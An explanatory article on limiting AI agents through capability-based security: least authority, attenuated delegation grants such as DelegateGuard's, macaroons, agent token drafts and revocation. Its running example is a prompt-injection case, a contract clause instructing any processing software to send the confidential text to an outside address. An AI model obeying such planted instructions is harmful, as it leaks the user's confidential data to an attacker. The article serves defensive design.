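# Limiting what a general AI agent can do through the specialized tools it directs

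## What does it mean to limit an agent through its tools?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions. Most agents today are built around a large language model, which on its own only produces text. To read a file, send an email or pay a bill, the agent calls a tool, which can be any program or service that a developer has connected to it. In larger systems, a general agent called the orchestrator splits a task and assigns the parts to tools and to specialists, which are models that each serve one narrow kind of task, such as formatting documents.

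An agent acts on the world through its tools, so a developer can try to limit it by controlling what those tools will do for it, without having to predict how the model will behave. Engineers faced a similar problem in computer security in the 1960s and 1970s, when they had to let many people's programs share one machine without damaging each other's files. Some of them developed an approach now called capability-based security. Developers who follow it give each part of a system the least authority it needs, ensure that authority can shrink but not grow when one part passes it to another, and keep the power to revoke it. These principles fit language models better in some respects than in others. They also suit the kind of design that K. Eric Drexler has argued for, in which many bounded services do the work of one general AI.

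### How an agent uses a tool

*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. A user types a request into a client program, which passes it to the model. The model plans a step and chooses a tool by its description, a short text in ordinary language about what the tool does and which arguments it takes. The model then writes a structured request to call the tool. An interpreter, which is an ordinary deterministic program inside the client, makes the call; the model never runs the tool itself. The interpreter adds the tool's reply to the text the model already had and runs the model again. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer for the user instead of another request.

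A developer can limit an agent at the interpreter, because tool calls pass through it. A check there can refuse a call regardless of what the model has written. Security engineers call such a check a reference monitor if it sits outside the program it restricts and every action must pass it before taking effect. Adam and colleagues design for the pessimistic case in which they trust the user and the user's policy, but not the model or the remote server that hosts the tools.

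The tool an orchestrator calls may be ordinary software, a specialist model, or another copy of the orchestrator. Ordinary software follows its code, but its description may not match that code. Adam and colleagues give the example of a tool described only as writing text to a file, which also reports the length of that text to a metrics service. A specialist model's effects are harder to predict, because it takes instructions in language, may read material from elsewhere, and returns text that the orchestrator then reads. A copy of the orchestrator has all of the orchestrator's skill, so it can be less dangerous than the original only if it has access to less.

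Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract in a one-page brief. The agent reads the contract, writes the summary, and passes it to a specialized tool for formatting. But the other side drafted the contract, and it contains a clause instructing any software that processes it to send the full text to an outside address. Whether the text leaks depends partly on whether the model follows that instruction and partly on what the system around the model allows it to do.

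### Authority and ability

Limiting an agent through its tools means restricting its authority, which is the set of effects it may cause, directly or through other systems. These limits don't change the model's ability, meaning its own skill and knowledge. For example, an agent that writes excellent emails has no authority to send one if nothing it can reach sends mail. A ten-line script that holds a company's payment credentials has a great deal of authority but almost no ability. However, an agent can also draw on the skill of any specialized tool it may call, so limiting its tools can limit the skill available to it.

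The words "or through others" matter because a program can cause effects that it has no direct right to cause. Mark Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) distinguishes permission, a direct right of access, from authority, which includes what a program can do through others. In its example, one program may write to the password file of a Unix machine and a second may not, but the second may send messages to the first, which writes whatever the second asks. The second program therefore has authority to change the password file, although no list of permissions shows it. The same thing can happen with the contract. The formatting specialist has no mail tool, but if the orchestrator has one and acts on instructions in the text that the specialist returns, the specialist has authority to send mail.

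Miller notes that working out who will end up with authority over what is intractable in general, because the answer depends on how every program along the way behaves. An analyst can get a safe overestimate by assuming that each program does everything its connections allow, or a tighter estimate by relying on the known behaviour of a few of them. For an agent, it matters a good deal which programs the analyst relies on. An engineer can hope to verify a short piece of checking code, but nobody can yet verify how a language model will respond to arbitrary text, so the safe course is to assume that the model might do anything its permissions allow.

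In writing about AI, "capability" nearly always means ability, as when a laboratory tests a model for dangerous capabilities, but in computer security it means a kind of token that conveys authority. The two senses were already mixed in 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket and, a few pages later, used "functional capability" in the everyday sense. Linux also uses the word for coarse administrative privileges that are not tied to any particular file or device. A proposal to "restrict an agent's capabilities" might therefore mean training a less skilled model or issuing fewer tickets, and evidence that one of these works is not evidence that the other does. The word "ability" can cover the first sense, which leaves "capability" for the token.

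### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On most computers, a program runs with all the rights of the person who started it. Miller gives the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs to draw in a window, receive mouse clicks and save a score. On an ordinary machine, it can also delete any file the player could delete and read the player's email. Security researchers call this ambient authority, which a program can use because of the user it runs as, without presenting a specific grant. When the program names a file, the operating system looks up whose program it is and opens the file if that user has access.

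Miller contrasts two Unix commands that copy a file. With `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives the program two names, and the program opens the files itself. That works only if `cp` already has the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and gives `cat` direct access to them. Ordinary Unix gives both programs the user's full authority, but only `cat` could do this job without it. The file-writing tool that Adam and colleagues describe works like `cp`. It takes a path as a string and writes to that path, which could be a test file in the user's project or the settings file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal.

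Broad standing rights are dangerous when a program has a bug, and they cause a subtler problem when a program works for more than one party. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) tells what it calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, and customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file called STAT in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

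Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to specify which it meant to use for a given write. He therefore calls it a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Barring the compiler from writing debugging output into SYSX would have blocked people who had a legitimate reason to put output there. Barring only the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The staff added a system call that let a program specify which of two authorities it was using, but then found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

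Prompt injection recreates this problem in agents. In prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its user. Adam and colleagues list it among the reasons why a model may give a tool the wrong arguments, with consequences such as deleted emails and overwritten configuration files. In the contract example, whoever drafted the clause has no right to use the lawyer's mail account, but the agent that reads it does. If the agent follows the clause, it uses its own authority to do what the drafter wants, just as the compiler used its licence on the file the customer named.

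The agent is in one way worse off than the compiler, because an outsider who writes text for it can propose the whole action. Hardy's customer could only supply a file name, and the compiler's code fixed everything else. The lawyer's request and the contract reach the model in the same stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks the first as an order and the second as something to summarize. Developers can train a model to disregard clauses that contain orders, and this is worth doing. But like the checks on file names that Hardy rejected, such training depends on the deputy recognizing each bad request, and it leaves in place the rights that make a bad request harmful.

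### What a capability is

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and carries the right to use it in stated ways. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, whose 1966 paper on shared computers described giving each computation a list of capabilities. In a capability system, the company would give Hardy's compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass the compiler another for the debugging file as part of the request. A customer with no right to write to BILL could not pass the compiler a capability for that file, and typing its name would have no effect.

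Saltzer and Schroeder describe one way to make such a token unforgeable, in which the hardware attaches an extra bit to every word of memory. Ordinary write instructions always turn the bit off, one special instruction stores a genuine capability and turns the bit on, and the processor accepts a word as a capability only if the bit is on. A program can then copy a capability it has but cannot build one out of numbers. Between machines, cryptography makes the tokens unforgeable. In an agent, the natural arrangement is for the interpreter to keep the tokens in a table and for the model to refer to them by position, as a Unix program refers to an open file by a small number. If the model writes a number that has no entry in the table, the call fails.

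Miller lists four ways in which a program can come to hold a capability:

- By initial conditions: the program already holds it when the system starts. An agent that the lawyer launches with the contract file attached holds that file in this way.
- By parenthood: the program creates the resource, and at that moment is the only one to hold it. If the agent creates a new file for the summary, no other program can reach that file until the agent shares it.
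- By endowment: a program that already holds the capability creates another program and builds the capability into it. An orchestrator might start a formatting specialist with access to the summary and to nothing else.
- By introduction: a program that can already reach both parties sends one of them a message containing a capability for the other. Halfway through the job, the orchestrator might send the specialist access to a file with the law firm's logo.

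These four ways are the only ones, and from this Miller derives the rule "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of capabilities joins two groups of programs, nothing they do can join them. If a single program bridges the two groups, any new connection between them depends on what that program does. In an agent system, the bridge is usually the orchestrator. Learning a name is not one of the four ways. The clause can tell the agent the outside address, but an address is only data, and the agent cannot send anything there without a capability that reaches it.

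The rule holds only if nothing bypasses it. Miller does not count the programming language Java as a capability language, partly because some of its built-in names give access to powerful system functions, and a program that loads untrusted code cannot withhold those names from it. A general command shell that runs under the user's account also bypasses the rule, because it lets the model reach any file that account can open just by naming it. Miller also excludes covert channels from his analysis. These carry signals by routes nobody intended for communication.

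Applying Hardy's remedy to agents raises another difficulty. His compiler was fixed code that used one capability for statistics and the other for debugging output, so separating the capabilities was enough to keep the two uses apart. A language model that holds one capability for the contract and another for sending mail anywhere chooses at each step how to combine them, and the clause can influence that choice. Most of the protection therefore has to come from withholding capabilities from the model.

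### Least authority, attenuation and revocation

Least authority is the principle that each part of a system gets only the authority its task needs. In their classic statement of it, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that investigators would also have fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Miller finds it unclear whether by privilege they meant permission or authority, and argues for authority, since indirect effects can do as much harm as direct ones. He also insists that a program must still have enough authority to do its job, because a Solitaire program that cannot save a score is safe but not very useful. For agents, Adam and colleagues would give each tool only the permissions necessary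 to achieve what the user intends. They point out that these permissions vary from call to call. For example, a user may want a tool to publish a project's files, but not if one of them contains a secret key.

A grant records which operations its holder may perform, on which data, toward which destinations and for how long, and whether the holder may pass the grant on. Attenuation means making a narrower grant out of a wider one. In Saltzer and Schroeder's design, every capability carries separate bits for reading and writing, so one user can hold a read-only capability for something that another can change. Miller describes a more flexible method, in which the giver puts a small program in front of the resource to forward some requests and drop the rest. This can turn a capability to send mail to anyone into one to send mail only to the lawyer. The sequence of grants from the user through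 the orchestrator to the last specialist is called a delegation chain. If every link can only narrow the grant it received, which takes formal rules to guarantee, the last specialist can hold no more than the user gave the first agent.

Revocation means ending a grant before it would have expired. Simple capabilities provide no way to do this. Saltzer and Schroeder imagine a user, Doe, who lets another user, Smith, read a block of data and then realizes that it contains something confidential. Smith has stored a copy of the capability somewhere Doe doesn't know about, so Doe can only cut off access by destroying the data. They conclude that revocation requires indirection, an intermediate step between the holder and the resource. Miller explains one version, which he takes from work by David Redell in 1974. The giver hands out a go-between that forwards requests to the real resource only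 while a switch is on, and keeps control of the switch. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, classes the belief that capability-based access can't be revoked as a myth. Revocation stops further access, but it does not remove any copy of the contract that the specialist has already made.

### The contract under a narrow grant

If the lawyer's agent runs with ambient authority, it can read every file the lawyer can read and write to anyone the lawyer can write to. Only the model's judgment can then prevent the clause from causing a leak. Suppose instead that the interpreter holds two capabilities for the task, one to read this contract and one to create a single output file. The model may still follow the clause and request an email, but the interpreter will reject the request because it has no capability for mail. Nobody has to foresee the clause or write a rule against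 it, because the interpreter rejects anything that hasn't been granted. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle fail-safe defaults. They recommend it because a mistake in such a system tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through.

The task gets harder if the lawyer also wants the agent to email the brief to a client. The agent then needs a sink, which is any place where data can go, such as an address, a file or a web service. An attenuated capability can fix the client's address as the only destination, so the clause cannot redirect the message. But the clause could still lead the model to paste the full contract into an email that should have contained one page, or to leave an awkward liability term out of the summary. No limit on tools will prevent the omission, because the lawyer authorized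 the agent to write the summary.

The formatting specialist needs the summary and somewhere to put the finished page, but not the contract. An orchestrator that forwards its whole working text along with the request, which is often the easiest thing to build, also sends the contract, including the clause. This is a particular concern if another company runs the specialist on its own servers, because sending it text already discloses that text to the company.

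## How can an agent give a specialist less authority than it holds?

When an orchestrator asks a specialist to format a brief, it has to hand over some authority along with the text. It is easiest to give the specialist all of the orchestrator's rights, but then a specialist that obeys the clause hidden in the contract can do anything the orchestrator could. Attenuation avoids this by giving the specialist a narrower grant. The orchestrator cannot be the only judge of whether the grant is narrower, because it has read the contract too and may already be acting on the clause. Ordinary code has to check the grant, either by keeping a central table of grants or by verifying cryptographic tokens that the agents carry.

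### A grant as a set of limits

The leading example in *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) closely matches the lawyer's case, with a clause that tells the software to send the contract's restrictive covenants to an outside web address. The paper describes a reference monitor that keeps a central table of grants. Each grant has seven fields, written G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩. The sets below come from the paper, but the depths of 1 and 0 are added for illustration.

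| Field | What it records | Orchestrator's grant | Formatter's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | holder | orchestrator | formatter |
| p | purpose | contract.summarize | contract.summarize/format |
| L | labels of the data the holder may carry | {contract.confidential} | {contract.confidential} |
| O | operations | {read, transform, transmit, delegate} | {transform, transmit} |
| S | sinks | {user.response, internal} | {user.response} |
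| d | remaining levels of delegation | 1 | 0 |
| r | whether someone has revoked the grant | no | no |

Each capability in this system points to one grant and to its parent, if it has one. A trusted program called the adapter creates the root grant, which is the first in a chain, from the user's request. No model can create a root grant. The software that fetches data also labels it. For example, an email connector would mark a private thread as private. A summary of a contract is supposed to keep the contract's label.

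To do anything with data, an agent sends the monitor a proposal that names the agent itself, a purpose, an operation, a sink and the labels on the data. The monitor allows the action only if all of these conditions hold:

- The agent making the proposal is the holder of the grant.
- The purpose of the action equals the grant's purpose or falls under it.
- The operation is in O.
- Every label on the data is in L.
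- The sink is in S.
- Nobody has revoked this grant or any grant above it in the chain.

The formatter can therefore send the finished page to the user. If it follows the clause and tries to send the covenants to `external.webhook`, the monitor blocks the attempt because that sink is not in S. The monitor also blocks the formatter from opening the contract file, because the formatter has no read operation, and from using the orchestrator's capability, because the formatter is not its holder.

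In this example, the label doesn't distinguish a one-page summary from the full contract. Both carry `contract.confidential`, so if the orchestrator sends the formatter the whole text, the monitor will let the formatter pass it on to `user.response`. This is harmless when the user is the lawyer who supplied the contract. If the sink were a client's address, the adapter would need a separate label for the summary.

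### Why no chain can exceed the user's grant

The orchestrator may be the agent that goes wrong. Suppose it obeys the clause and asks the monitor to give the formatter two sinks, `user.response` and `external.webhook`. The monitor creates a child grant G_c from a parent grant G_p only if:

- purpose(G_c) equals purpose(G_p) or falls under it
- labels(G_c) ⊆ labels(G_p)
- operations(G_c) ⊆ operations(G_p)
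- sinks(G_c) ⊆ sinks(G_p)
- depth(G_c) < depth(G_p)

The parent must also be active and have a depth above zero. The orchestrator's own sinks are `user.response` and `internal`. The requested set contains a sink that is neither of these, so the monitor refuses the grant before the formatter starts. Tran-Truong and colleagues count an over-wide grant as a security failure even if nobody uses it, because it leaves in place authority that the user never gave.

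These conditions imply by induction that no chain of grants can exceed the user's grant, however long it is. Call the user's grant G₀ and the successive grants below it G₁, G₂ and so on. G₀ does not exceed itself. If the sinks of some grant Gₖ are a subset of G₀'s, then so are the sinks of Gₖ₊₁, because the monitor creates Gₖ₊₁ only after checking that its sinks are a subset of Gₖ's. The same reasoning covers labels, operations and purposes. Any action the monitor allows under the last grant therefore uses an operation, a sink and labels that G₀ contains. Depth must fall by at least one at each step and cannot go below zero, so if G₀ has depth 3, any one chain can have at most three delegations.

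This argument assumes that only the adapter creates root grants, that the monitor checks every child grant, and that every action which moves data passes through the monitor. It assumes nothing about how the models behave. The third assumption takes the most work to satisfy, because tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to delegate all have to pass through the monitor. Tran-Truong and colleagues add that a deployment needs a network rule to stop agents from opening direct connections to arbitrary machines. A general command shell would defeat the scheme for the same reason it defeats Miller's rule about connectivity.

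The upper bound is also only the grant the adapter wrote, which may be wider than the user intended. If the adapter puts `external.webhook` in the root grant, the monitor will enforce that grant as written.

A single grant can also be too wide because the monitor tests each field separately. Suppose the lawyer wants the contract summary to go to the client and a fee estimate to go to the accounts department. One grant with both labels and both sinks allows those two transfers, but it also lets the agent send the fee estimate to the client. Two grants, each with one label and one sink, would prevent this, but the orchestrator has to keep track of more grants and use the right one for each message.

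### Macaroons: conditions that a holder can add but not remove

A central table works well when one organization runs everything, but less well if the formatter belongs to another company or the files are in a storage service that isn't connected to the law firm's monitor. The orchestrator could relay each of the formatter's requests to the storage service itself, or ask the service to issue a narrower credential for every subtask. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) describe both approaches as common among cloud services, but object to the delay and extra trust they involve. They designed the macaroon, a credential that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone.

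A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a standard keyed hash. This function takes a secret key and a message and returns a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the string easily, but without the key nobody can feasibly produce the right string for a new message, and nobody can work back from the string to the key. For the lawyer's files, it would work as follows:

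1. The storage service holds a secret root key K. It picks a random identifier, id, computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id), and gives the orchestrator id and s₀.
2. The orchestrator wants the formatter to reach only one file. It writes the caveat c₁, "file = brief.txt", and computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), with the old signature serving as the key. It gives the formatter id, c₁ and s₁, and keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The formatter wants a spell-checker to read the file but not change it. It adds the caveat c₂, "operation = read", computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂), and gives the spell-checker id, c₁, c₂ and s₂.
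4. The spell-checker sends its request to the storage service along with the macaroon. The service finds K from the identifier, recomputes s₀, s₁ and s₂ in turn, and compares the result with the signature it received. It then checks that both caveats are true of the request.

To write to the file, the spell-checker would have to remove or change c₂. A macaroon without c₂ needs the signature s₁, which the spell-checker has never had and cannot compute from s₂. Changing "read" to "write" fails too, because computing the new signature also requires s₁ as the key. Adding a looser caveat such as "operation = read or write" has no effect, because the service requires every caveat to hold. However, anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, because the current signature is the only key needed.

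DelegateGuard's monitor has to compare each child grant with its parent. Macaroons make this comparison unnecessary, because a holder cannot derive one that grants more authority than the original. In an example from Birgisson and colleagues, a web forum holds a macaroon for data blocks 100 to 500 at a storage service. The forum derives a second macaroon that lets a single user reach block 235 from one network address until a set time. The storage service is not involved until the user's request arrives.

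A caveat can also require evidence from a third service. For example, the orchestrator might require the firm's login service to confirm that the lawyer is still logged in. The orchestrator creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat. The login service can decrypt one copy, which comes with the condition it should check. The storage service can decrypt the other because it is encrypted with the macaroon's signature at that point in the chain, which the storage service can recompute. If the lawyer is logged in, the login service uses the key to sign a second macaroon, called a discharge, and the formatter presents both macaroons to the storage service. The storage service can verify the discharge without any prior relationship with the login service. A discharge may be valid for only a few seconds, so a system can require fresh evidence for each request.

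Macaroons have two weaknesses that matter for agents. Checking a macaroon requires the root key, which can also be used to forge macaroons, so only the service that issued a macaroon can check it. Macaroons are also bearer credentials by default, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it within its caveats. A caveat that ties the macaroon to a network address or a fresh login reduces the risk from copying, but the holder has to remember to add it. Adoption is also a problem, and in a talk Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

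### Tokens tied to tools and their arguments

Most web services already use a different standard, OAuth, which lets a user authorize one application to act on an account at another service without sharing a password. An authorization server gives the application a token whose scope specifies a kind of access, such as reading mail. An orchestrator can't use a scope that broad to limit a specialist to reading a single message.

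OAuth has extensions that address parts of this problem. Token Exchange lets an agent swap its token for one with a smaller scope, but the agent has to contact the authorization server at every step of the chain. Rich Authorization Requests let a token describe permissions in much more detail, but they do not define how a holder could narrow a token or how anyone could verify a series of such changes. OAuth can also list the agents that have acted on a user's behalf. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this list identifies each agent but leaves out the limits that applied at each step.

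*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format to fill the gap. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols. Each token lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may give each argument. In the draft's example, a root token lets an agent read either of two quarterly reports and use a search tool without restriction. The root token lasts an hour and allows up to three delegations. Its holder derives a second token that covers only the third-quarter report, excludes the search tool and lasts half an hour.

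Other constraints can limit a number to a range or exclude particular values. If a token constrains any argument of a tool, the checking program rejects calls that include an argument the token does not name or omit one that it names. Without this rule, an agent could obey the limit on the file path but add an argument that nobody had considered, such as an address to which the tool should send a copy.

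Every token contains its holder's public key. To derive a child token, the holder writes a new one, puts the recipient's public key in it and signs it with the private key that matches its own token. The agent that finally calls the tool presents the whole chain. The checking program needs only the public key of the root issuer, and works through the chain without any network connection:

1. It verifies the root token's signature with the issuer's public key.
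2. For each later token, it verifies the signature with the public key named in the parent token. It also checks that the child contains a hash of that exact parent.
3. It checks that the child expires no later than the parent, respects the limit on delegations, lists no new tools and constrains every argument at least as tightly.
4. It checks that the last token allows the requested tool and arguments, and that the agent has signed this particular call with its own private key.

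Because a signature replaces the shared secret, any service can verify the chain without being able to forge one. Niyikiza notes that tokens in agent systems pass through model context, tool results and messages, where other components can see them. Because each call is signed, a copied token is useless without the private key. If an orchestrator holds similar tokens for two clients' tasks, the parent hash prevents anyone from presenting a child token derived for the first client as part of the second client's task.

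The change also removes a safeguard that macaroons have, because a holder writes each child token from scratch and can give it more authority than the parent had. Only the comparison in step 3 catches this. The rules for comparing are simple in most cases. For example, a range must lie inside the parent's range, and a list of allowed values must be a subset of the parent's list. The checker rejects any pair of constraint types for which the draft has no rule. Niyikiza describes the comparison as the novel part of the design, and its formal verification is still in progress. An automated search has found no counterexample with up to eight constraints and eight values, which is encouraging but not a proof.

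When Niki Niyikiza announced the draft on the OAuth working group's mailing list in June 2026, Neil Madden asked why it did not use macaroons, and observed that a parent token stays valid after its holder derives a child token. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the program checking a chain often belongs to a different organization from the issuer and should not need a shared secret. Parent tokens stay valid on purpose, so that an orchestrator can equip several specialists and keep its own authority. Niyikiza conceded that the tokens lack the protection macaroons get from replacing the old key whenever someone adds a caveat. Security therefore depends on each agent keeping its private key secret. In practice, the interpreter should hold the key, so that text in a contract cannot lead the model to reveal it.

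Tokens have two further limits, even if the checking is perfect. They do not control how often an agent makes an authorized call, or in what order it makes several. And a token can allow the path `/data/q3-report.pdf`, but that path is a string, which the tool, like `cp`, must still resolve to the right file.

The draft is far from being a standard. Niyikiza posted the second and current version on 15 June 2026 as an individual submission, and it expires on 17 December 2026. It also has many competitors. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant in the OAuth group used Claude to search for drafts about agents and delegation, and counted 32 from the previous six months, including seven on how delegation should work. The chair replied that the group's existing documents would take priority over all of them. One later draft, *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026),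 takes a similar approach to Niyikiza's and is meant to converge with it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues from organizations including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, favors applying existing standards to agents over defining new protocols. For now, a developer who wants agents to narrow their own tokens offline has to choose a format and persuade every service involved to accept it.

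### Choosing what to pass on, and to whom

All of these checks catch a child grant that is wider than its parent, but not one that is only wider than the subtask needs. An orchestrator can give the formatter all its own labels, operations and sinks and still pass DelegateGuard's test, as long as it lowers the depth by one. Niyikiza's rules even allow a child token with exactly the parent's tools, constraints and lifetime, which can be useful when an agent moves its work to a new process.

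*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), proposes a framework for delegation among AI agents and people, which they hope will inform future protocols. Under this framework, an agent that delegates part of a task must never pass on its full authority, and must grant permission for only the resources the subtask requires. The permission should also limit operations, for instance to reading certain rows of a database or running one function.

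The rules for granting access could vary with the stakes. In areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure, an agent would receive access only when a task needs it and only for as long as the task lasts, in some cases after a person has approved it. For routine work that is easy to undo, agents could hold standing permissions based on their organization, safety certification or reputation. This would make routine work considerably easier, but such permissions closely resemble ambient authority, and an injected instruction could use them in any task.

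Their most distinctive suggestion is "meta-permissions", which govern the permissions an agent may grant to others. An agent that is competent to use some access may not be competent to judge who else should have it. In that case, they suggest, it may need to consult an outside verifier before delegating. Neither DelegateGuard's conditions nor Niyikiza's draft restricts who may receive a child grant. The lawyer's orchestrator could choose any formatting service, even one run by the other party to the contract, and still pass every subset check. A meta-permission could limit the orchestrator to services the firm has approved.

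### Why purpose is harder to check than a file or an address

An agent can easily narrow a specialist's access to files, addresses and operations because a program can compare them. It can check whether an address is on a list, and whether one list is a subset of another. For file paths, the program has to resolve any dots before it compares, because a path like `/contracts/acme/../../billing` begins with the client's folder but leads somewhere else. The comparison then has a definite answer.

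Purposes have no such structure of their own. DelegateGuard writes them as strings and counts one purpose as falling under another if it starts with the other's full name followed by a slash. `contract.summarize/format` therefore falls under `contract.summarize`, but so would `contract.summarize/send-to-rival`, because DelegateGuard compares only the characters. The resulting order makes sense only if the person or program that named the purposes chose sensible names.

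A similar difficulty arises when an agent acts, because the monitor can check whether the purpose the formatter declares matches the one in the grant, but not whether the action serves it. Sending the same page to the same address could be part of the job or part of a leak, and an agent influenced by the hidden clause can declare whichever purpose the grant allows. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried attacks that manipulated the purpose string, but these failed because the labels and sinks still limited what the agent could do. The string is more useful if trusted workflow code assigns it, since it can then stop one step of a job from using a grant meant for another. It also gives auditors a record of what each grant was for. Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such strings cannot express the purposes of every workflow.

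Niyikiza's conditions for adding a new kind of constraint show why it is difficult to write purposes in ordinary language and ask a model to compare them. The procedure for deciding whether a child constraint is at least as strict as its parent must always finish, and any two implementations must give the same answer. The procedure may reject some children that are in fact narrower, but it must never accept one that allows something the parent forbids. The checker therefore has to compare one whole policy with another, as well as judge individual calls.

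Two lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether "prepare a brief for the client" is narrower than "summarize the contract", because a brief might contain only a summary or might also add advice. A language model would give some answer, but nobody could show that it never accepts a wider purpose, and the hidden clause might influence the answer if the model had read the contract. A designer can instead translate the purpose into terms that a program can compare, such as a specific file, two operations and an address, but the translation loses some of the meaning. For example, "summarize the contract for the client" becomes permission to read one file and send text to one address, which also permits sending the client the full contract.

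## How can authority be taken back once it has been passed on?

Even a narrow grant can remain in force after it is no longer needed. Suppose the lawyer notices the strange clause and cancels the summary while the formatter is still working. The formatter's grant covers only one brief and one destination, but the lawyer no longer wants it to use either. To stop it, the system has to cut the formatter's connection to the file, and the cancellation has to reach the program that checks the formatter's requests before the formatter acts again.

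### Caretakers and membranes

Capability researchers call Redell's go-between a caretaker. In this case, the orchestrator's interpreter would give the formatter a forwarder for the brief and keep the switch that turns the forwarder off. If the formatter has shared its access with a spell-checker, turning off the forwarder also ends the spell-checker's access, because the spell-checker holds only the forwarder. This works even if the interpreter has no record of the spell-checker.

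A simple caretaker cannot revoke further capabilities that the resource gives out. Suppose the formatter uses a forwarder for the client's folder to open a file. The folder returns a capability for that file, and the forwarder passes it on unchanged, giving the formatter direct access that the switch does not control. A membrane prevents this by wrapping every capability that comes out in another forwarder tied to the same switch. It also wraps capabilities that go in, since the formatter could otherwise send the folder an object and later receive a direct capability through that object. The switch can then cut off every capability the formatter obtained through the original grant. Ordinary text still passes through as a copy, and the membrane does not affect capabilities that the formatter obtained elsewhere.

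### How long stale authority lasts

A caretaker works immediately because every request passes through it. Tokens that agents carry between services don't have this property, so a service may accept a token after the lawyer has cancelled the task. There are three common ways to limit this stale authority:

- Short expiry: each token lasts for a short time, and the issuer stops renewing it after a cancellation.
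- A revocation list: the issuer publishes a list of cancelled tokens, and each service checks its own copy of the list whenever an agent presents a token.
- Cascading cancellation: a central monitor marks a grant and all its descendants as revoked, and consults those marks before every action.

Suppose tokens last 30 seconds, services fetch a new copy of the list every 5 seconds, and the formatter makes two calls a second. The worst cases are as follows, if news of the cancellation reaches the issuer, list or monitor at once:

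| Method | Longest survival of stale authority | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 30-second token | 30 seconds | 60 |
| List fetched every 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Cascading cancellation in a central table | none after the monitor marks the grant | none, except calls it has already allowed |

If revocations come at random moments, the averages for the token and the list are half these figures. Any delay in delivering news of a revocation adds to them. In *VERA*, a proposal for revoking delegations between agents, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) suggest planning for v(TTL + δ) stale operations, where v is the number of operations per second, TTL is how long a credential or stored answer stays valid, and δ is the time that news of a revocation takes to arrive. With a delay of one second, the token allows up to 62 stale calls and the list allows up to 12.

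The methods also differ in how they revoke the authority of the formatter's own delegates. Expiry does this automatically if no child token can outlast its parent. With a revocation list, the service has to look up every token in the chain. If it looks up only the last one, it will accept the spell-checker's token even though the orchestrator's token is on the list. The monitor that Tran-Truong and colleagues built checks the whole lineage before each action, which takes one or two microseconds. This adds little delay inside one organization, but between organizations each check requires a network request.

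Developers can combine expiry with a list of revoked tokens. The list stays short because the issuer can remove tokens once they expire. If a service cannot fetch the current list and keeps using an old copy, expiry still limits how long a revoked token works.

### Offline checking or immediate revocation

Niyikiza's tokens let a service verify a whole delegation chain without contacting anyone. But a signature proves only that someone granted the authority, and it remains valid after the lawyer cancels the task. Unless the service receives updates, it cannot distinguish a current grant from a cancelled one. Better cryptography cannot solve this problem, because the holder signed the token before the lawyer cancelled the task.

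*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a short-lived token for each tool call. It uses signatures that a service can verify offline, but its gateway also checks current records to see whether anyone has revoked the token. In VERA, Liu and colleagues move more of the checking offline. A service that has received a signed revocation can work out which agents lose authority without asking a central server. It can also detect a revocation log that someone has rolled back to an earlier version. However, their design does not cover how revocations are delivered, so a delayed or suppressed update leaves old authority in force.

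A sensible compromise is to require a fresh check with the issuer only before actions that could do lasting harm if the authority had been revoked seconds earlier. Tomašev and colleagues argue that actions such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an external email need stricter controls than reversible ones such as drafting an email. The formatter could therefore lay out the page using a 30-second token, but would have to confirm with the issuer that its authority is still valid before sending the page to the client. If the issuer is unreachable, the formatter has to wait before sending it.

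### Work that wakes after the task has ended

Many agent systems put subtasks in a queue. The orchestrator may queue the formatting job at noon, the lawyer may cancel the task at 12:05, and the formatter may start at 12:10. If the system checked authority only when the job was queued, the formatter would still send the unwanted page, even if it had followed its instructions and never read the malicious clause.

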